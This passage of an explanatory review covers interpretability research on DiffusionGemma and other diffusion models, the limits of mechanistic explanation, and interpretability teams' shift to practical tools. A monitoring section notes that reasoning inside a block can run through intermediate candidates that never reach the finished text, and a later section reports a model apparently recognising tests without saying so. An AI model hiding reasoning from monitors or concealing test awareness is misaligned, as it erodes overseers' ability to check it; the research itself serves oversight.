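In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured this order in 600 runs on six kinds of task. They recorded the step at which the sampler first kept each token, and compared these steps with the tokens' positions using Kendall's tau. Tau is close to 1 if tokens settle from left to right and 0 if position makes no difference. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of tokens the sampler first kept in the same step, which leaves their order unknown.

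| Task | Kendall's tau | Pairs kept in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma thus has a moderate tendency to work from left to right, except in structured data. The tendency is stronger across longer stretches of text. When Asaria and colleagues divided the mathematics answers into stretches of 64 tokens and compared when each began to settle, tau rose to 0.91. The Alignment Forum follow-up also found a general left-to-right bias, and found that the order depends on the direction of the reasoning in a task as well. This dependence fits Engels and colleagues' observation that the model often writes the main loop of a program before the variables that come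 earlier in the code.

These measurements require some care. Unused positions at the end of a block fill up with end markers very early, and including them would have produced a tau of about −0.9. In 380 of the 600 runs, the sampler also dropped at least one token that it had previously kept, so the order refers to when the sampler first kept a token. (Asaria and colleagues describe the dropped positions as masked, whereas the technical report explains that the sampler fills them with random tokens.)

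Asaria and colleagues also caution that the order in which tokens settle does not establish how they influenced one another. In the letter experiment, adding H to the candidates changed the second letter even though H was never the leading choice, so a token can influence others before the sampler keeps it, or even if the sampler never does. If "York" settles before "New", "New" may still have made "York" likely.

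The technical report cites both Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues as evidence that DiffusionGemma retains its algorithmic transparency, but neither study supports that conclusion. The first found that the states are largely readable, and the second measured an order. Engels and colleagues write in their summary that they still consider the model less algorithmically transparent than comparable ordinary language models.

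The sampler's entropies may have a more practical use in identifying reliable answers, but only for some kinds of task. In mathematics problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time. For factual questions, the figure was 47%, no better than guessing.

### Can a monitor spot what influenced an answer?

Readable reasoning also matters for safety, because developers can have a second language model, called a monitor, check it for signs of misbehaviour. Engels and colleagues tested whether monitors could do this as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. In some tests, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint affected the model's answer, the monitor had to detect this from the written response. In other tests, the monitor had to identify a theorem that the model must have used.

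The monitor did about equally well with both models on the six of twelve datasets that allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model reacted too little to the change in the question, and in the last, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4, which normally makes monitoring harder, so the comparison may slightly understate how readable its responses are.

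A more important limit is that the responses ran over many blocks. DiffusionGemma finishes each block before starting the next, so any reasoning that continues into a new block has to pass through finished text, as it does in an ordinary language model. Within a block, the model can use an intermediate word or number, like the 3 that became "Gold", that doesn't appear in the finished text. Good results on long responses therefore don't show that a monitor could follow reasoning that fits into a single block of 256 tokens. Engels and colleagues propose testing short responses separately and also giving monitors the intermediate candidates. Seeing the candidates might even make DiffusionGemma easier to monitor than Gemma 4, but the monitor would have to read far more text.

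### Topic, sentiment and style in four other models

The tokens and vectors don't show what happens inside a step. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study this in four text diffusion models: MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), Dream (7 billion) and LLaDA (8 billion). They looked for features that respond differently to sports and business news, to positive and negative film reviews, and to formal and informal writing. They then tracked how active these features were as the models generated text.

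Text diffusion models differ in when features for topic, sentiment and style rise during generation. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their total rise within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA, sentiment features rose earlier, with about 72% of their rise in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27–35% for topic and style. In Dream, none of the features rose until the last quarter of the run, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Dream's origin as an ordinary language model.

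A feature's activity might rise only after other parts of the network have settled the topic, or while the topic could still change, so the rise doesn't reliably show when the topic was decided. A re-noising experiment, which blanks out part of the text again, would measure the decision more directly.

Zhou and colleagues instead tested the timing by steering the models, comparing edits of constant strength with edits that were strongest when the relevant features normally rise fastest. Across seven tasks, the timed edits struck a better balance between producing the intended property and keeping the text fluent. They also did better than edits limited to a fixed part of the run, so the advantage did not come only from editing fewer steps.

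Zhou and colleagues also predicted that timed edits would help more with properties whose features rise within a short period than with those whose features rise gradually, and their experiments confirmed this. This is stronger evidence than a successful edit alone, because they used measurements from ordinary runs to predict the result of an intervention.

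## Can a full explanation be had in principle?

The two-head circuit that places one shape above another explains a small part of what a small model does. With enough work, researchers may be able to extend such accounts to a whole image generator, or a full explanation may be impossible. The weights and the sampler's code determine every number in a run, so in one sense they are already a complete description, but nobody can reason with billions of numbers. A full explanation would have to be far shorter than the network and still correctly predict the effects of changing a part of it.

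### Complete access

Nothing in a neural network is hidden, which is the main reason to expect that an explanation is possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's operations as they like, which they cannot do with a brain's. A deterministic diffusion run offers the same access, since an experimenter can repeat it with only a single activation changed.

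Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. The same paper describes research on language models' mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field has many intriguing results but little agreement on the concepts that would connect them. Researchers don't agree on what parts an explanation should divide a network into.

### What the parts might be

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) founded the study of circuits on three claims about neural networks in general: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. The linear representation hypothesis adds that a network encodes each property along one or a few directions in activation space. If this hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis are both right, a good enough dictionary would list the network's working parts. But sparse autoencoders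 trained on the same language model can produce different dictionaries, so it isn't clear that any of them is the right list.

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who helped write *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers don't need a dictionary because the natural parts are individual neurons. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says this was a misreading, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination. On this view, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have grown from one job into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

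In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that a neuron's activity had one main job in roughly 90% of cases, two related jobs in about 7%, and no known job in 2–4%. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and that researchers can predict when neurons fire.

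Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The evidence comes from image classifiers and language models. If the same is true of denoisers, researchers could avoid unstable dictionaries, because neurons are part of the network itself. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine and whether their roles change during a run.

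An explanation could also take a form other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites studies from the 1990s that grouped the hidden activity of a recurrent network into states and described its processing as moves from one state to another. This might suit diffusion models, which also run one network repeatedly on a changing state. But an image generator's states vary continuously, so grouping them would be much harder.

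For diffusion models in particular, Tinaz and colleagues argue that the shared training objective should produce similar concepts in any architecture. Part of the argument is sound. Suppose the images compatible with one noisy state are mostly dogs, and those compatible with another are mostly cats. An accurate denoiser has to respond differently to the two states, so its activations must contain information that distinguishes them. But the objective doesn't determine how the activations encode that information, or which layers use it.

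Wang, Fan and Pan trained models to draw two shapes, using three different prompt encoders. Heads that produce a gradient across the picture appeared with all three, but the circuits took the spatial relation from different words. A shared objective may therefore produce similar features without producing the same circuits. That is less similarity between models than Olah and colleagues proposed.

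### Is any description short enough?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network has a description that people could understand. The code that defines an object-recognition network and how it learns fits in fewer than 100 lines, and students can follow it. But the millions of weights that training produces may have no comparable summary.

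Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. No such set of rules is known for Go. Any short list leaves out many others that would improve a player's game, and instructional books have largely failed to capture them.

They think that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children or clowns often hold them. Researchers have struggled to compress networks for recognising everyday objects below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks make no sense to a human reader.

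The argument concerns image classifiers, Go programs and brains, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to image generators, which have to draw balloons as well as recognise them. Even the simplest theories of diffusion contain a lot of data. Wang and Vastola's linear formula fits on one line, but applying it to 32 × 32-pixel colour pictures, which contain 3,072 numbers each, requires the variance of every number and the covariance of every pair, or about 4.7 million values. Kamb and Ganguli's formula is also short, but it needs the whole training set.

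Lillicrap and Kording recommend a similar division for networks and brains. Researchers would explain the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and treat what the network has learned as data too complicated to summarise. That would leave out how a trained network uses what it has learned, which circuit research studies.

Their standard is also demanding, since they say a useful description would let someone write a powerful network directly, without training it. Most questions about mechanisms need much less. A researcher can explain how a model places a square above a circle without listing everything the model has learned about squares. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified descriptions can help people predict and control a system, but they claim that no such description could perform a complex task by itself. So researchers might find good explanations of many separate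 behaviours even if the whole network has no short description.

Some evidence also suggests that training can make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes grokking, in which a model seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls during this change. A network's general methods may therefore have short descriptions even if its store of facts does not.

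Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of understanding. They say that people may eventually manage it, that someone may yet prove they can't, or that only a superhuman AI might be able to.

### Donkey Kong transistors

An explanation may exist even if researchers' methods don't find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a chip that engineers understand completely, from the family of processors used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings.

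The textbook explanation of the chip is that it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes its stored values or sends something to the outside world. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead them towards this explanation.

They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games, but they carry out simple general functions, such as parts of an addition. A researcher can therefore learn little about what they do from finding that one game needs them, and would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

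Other results were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another analysis reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some of which matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they did not reveal how the chip processes instructions.

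Researchers use similar methods, ablation and sparse autoencoders, to study diffusion models. A layer that restores Van Gogh's style may not be specialised in Van Gogh, just as those transistors are not specialised in Donkey Kong.

The study shows that complete data and popular methods may not be enough to find a full explanation. It doesn't show that a full explanation can be impossible, because the chip has one. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, since starting a game uses many functions at once. They add that a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to test.

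Wang, Fan and Pan's experiment comes closer to meeting these conditions, since its task is simple and it tests a specific hypothesis. But engineers built the chip from distinct modules with known functions, whereas training doesn't necessarily produce such modules.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. For diffusion models, researchers could set the weights of a small denoiser by hand, then check whether activation patching and sparse autoencoders recover the design.

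### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A method that finds an explanation may not find the only one. Different networks can produce the same trajectory, and a single network can have more than one explanation even when researchers know all its activations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

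A simpler network shows how one circuit can have more than one interpretation. It has two neurons, A and B, and its output is 3A − 2B:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two interpretations are correct for every input. In the first, A signals "at least one input is 1" and B signals "both are 1", so the output is 1 when A is on and B is off. The second uses a different threshold between "off" and "on" for each neuron. A then signals "both are 1" and B signals "at least one input is 1", so the output is 1 when B is on and A is off.

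An intervention can decide between the two interpretations. If we take a run in which only one input is 1 and replace B's value with 3, its value when both inputs are 1, the output becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0. The first interpretation predicts this, because B now signals "both". The second predicts no change, because B already signalled "at least one". The first interpretation also predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

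In practice, such tests may leave several candidates. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched their trained network for neurons that matched the steps of either one. In a perfect match, swapping activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. But training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Image generators are far larger and do far more, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations to expect for them.

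Part of the problem is that the test for circuits checks only whether a circuit can do the task by itself, not whether the full network relies on that circuit or whether the deleted parts mattered. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving anything out. They also suggest judging explanations by several criteria at once. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

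Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a denoiser agree about every possible intervention, choosing the wrong one will never cause a practical mistake. If they disagree about one, researchers can test it. Nobody can test every intervention on a large network, so an explanation is reliable mainly for the kinds of intervention already tested.

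### When the mapping does the work

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In the two-neuron example, the mapping was just a threshold between "off" and "on" for each neuron. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be as complicated as researchers like, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations identify the input uniquely.

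Roughly, this works because a powerful enough mapping can itself recover the input from the activations and run the algorithm. It can then choose new activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect, but the algorithm is in the mapping rather than the network. A probe that contained a copy of the denoiser would be uninformative for a similar reason.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with language models. Each sentence introduced two people, one of whom then gave or told something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Using flexible mappings, the researchers could perfectly match an algorithm for this task even to models with random weights, which could not do it.

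One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the same experiments, linear mappings matched the algorithm better as training progressed, roughly in line with the model's performance. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some properties nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

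Another remedy is to test the mapping on new cases. The flexible mappings mostly failed on test sentences containing names that were absent from their training data. This suggests they had learned facts about particular names rather than how the model works. Researchers can combine the two remedies by keeping the mapping simple, testing it on unfamiliar inputs and interventions, and checking that it fails on a network with random weights.

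The proof applies to networks that choose among a set of answers, so it doesn't directly cover denoisers, which output an array of numbers. Neither Sutter and colleagues nor Méloux and colleagues tested diffusion or flow models. But their concerns apply to any method that maps a denoiser's activations to a proposed algorithm. A good match is little evidence that the denoiser runs that algorithm until researchers have ruled out that the mapping itself produced the match.

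### From complete accounts to useful tools

Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring its progress on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Language models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers can catch fewer problems by reading their output. Anthropic also needs to find the causes of incidents, such as models attacking real computer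 systems. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translation tool. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

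The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The tool can suggest what a model is representing, but it doesn't show how the model computed it. Tools that predict a bad picture from early attention maps are useful in the same limited way.

Both teams' decisions mainly concern language models. Neither decision is strong evidence that full explanations are impossible, because a team may set aside a goal when progress is slow or other work is more urgent.

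Others are still pursuing the original goal. Cammarata thinks researchers can study neurons and circuits directly and use AI agents to run many experiments. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. AI agents might also make the length of an explanation less of an obstacle. An agent could search a description too long for anyone to read and answer questions about the network, and researchers could test those answers by intervening on the network.
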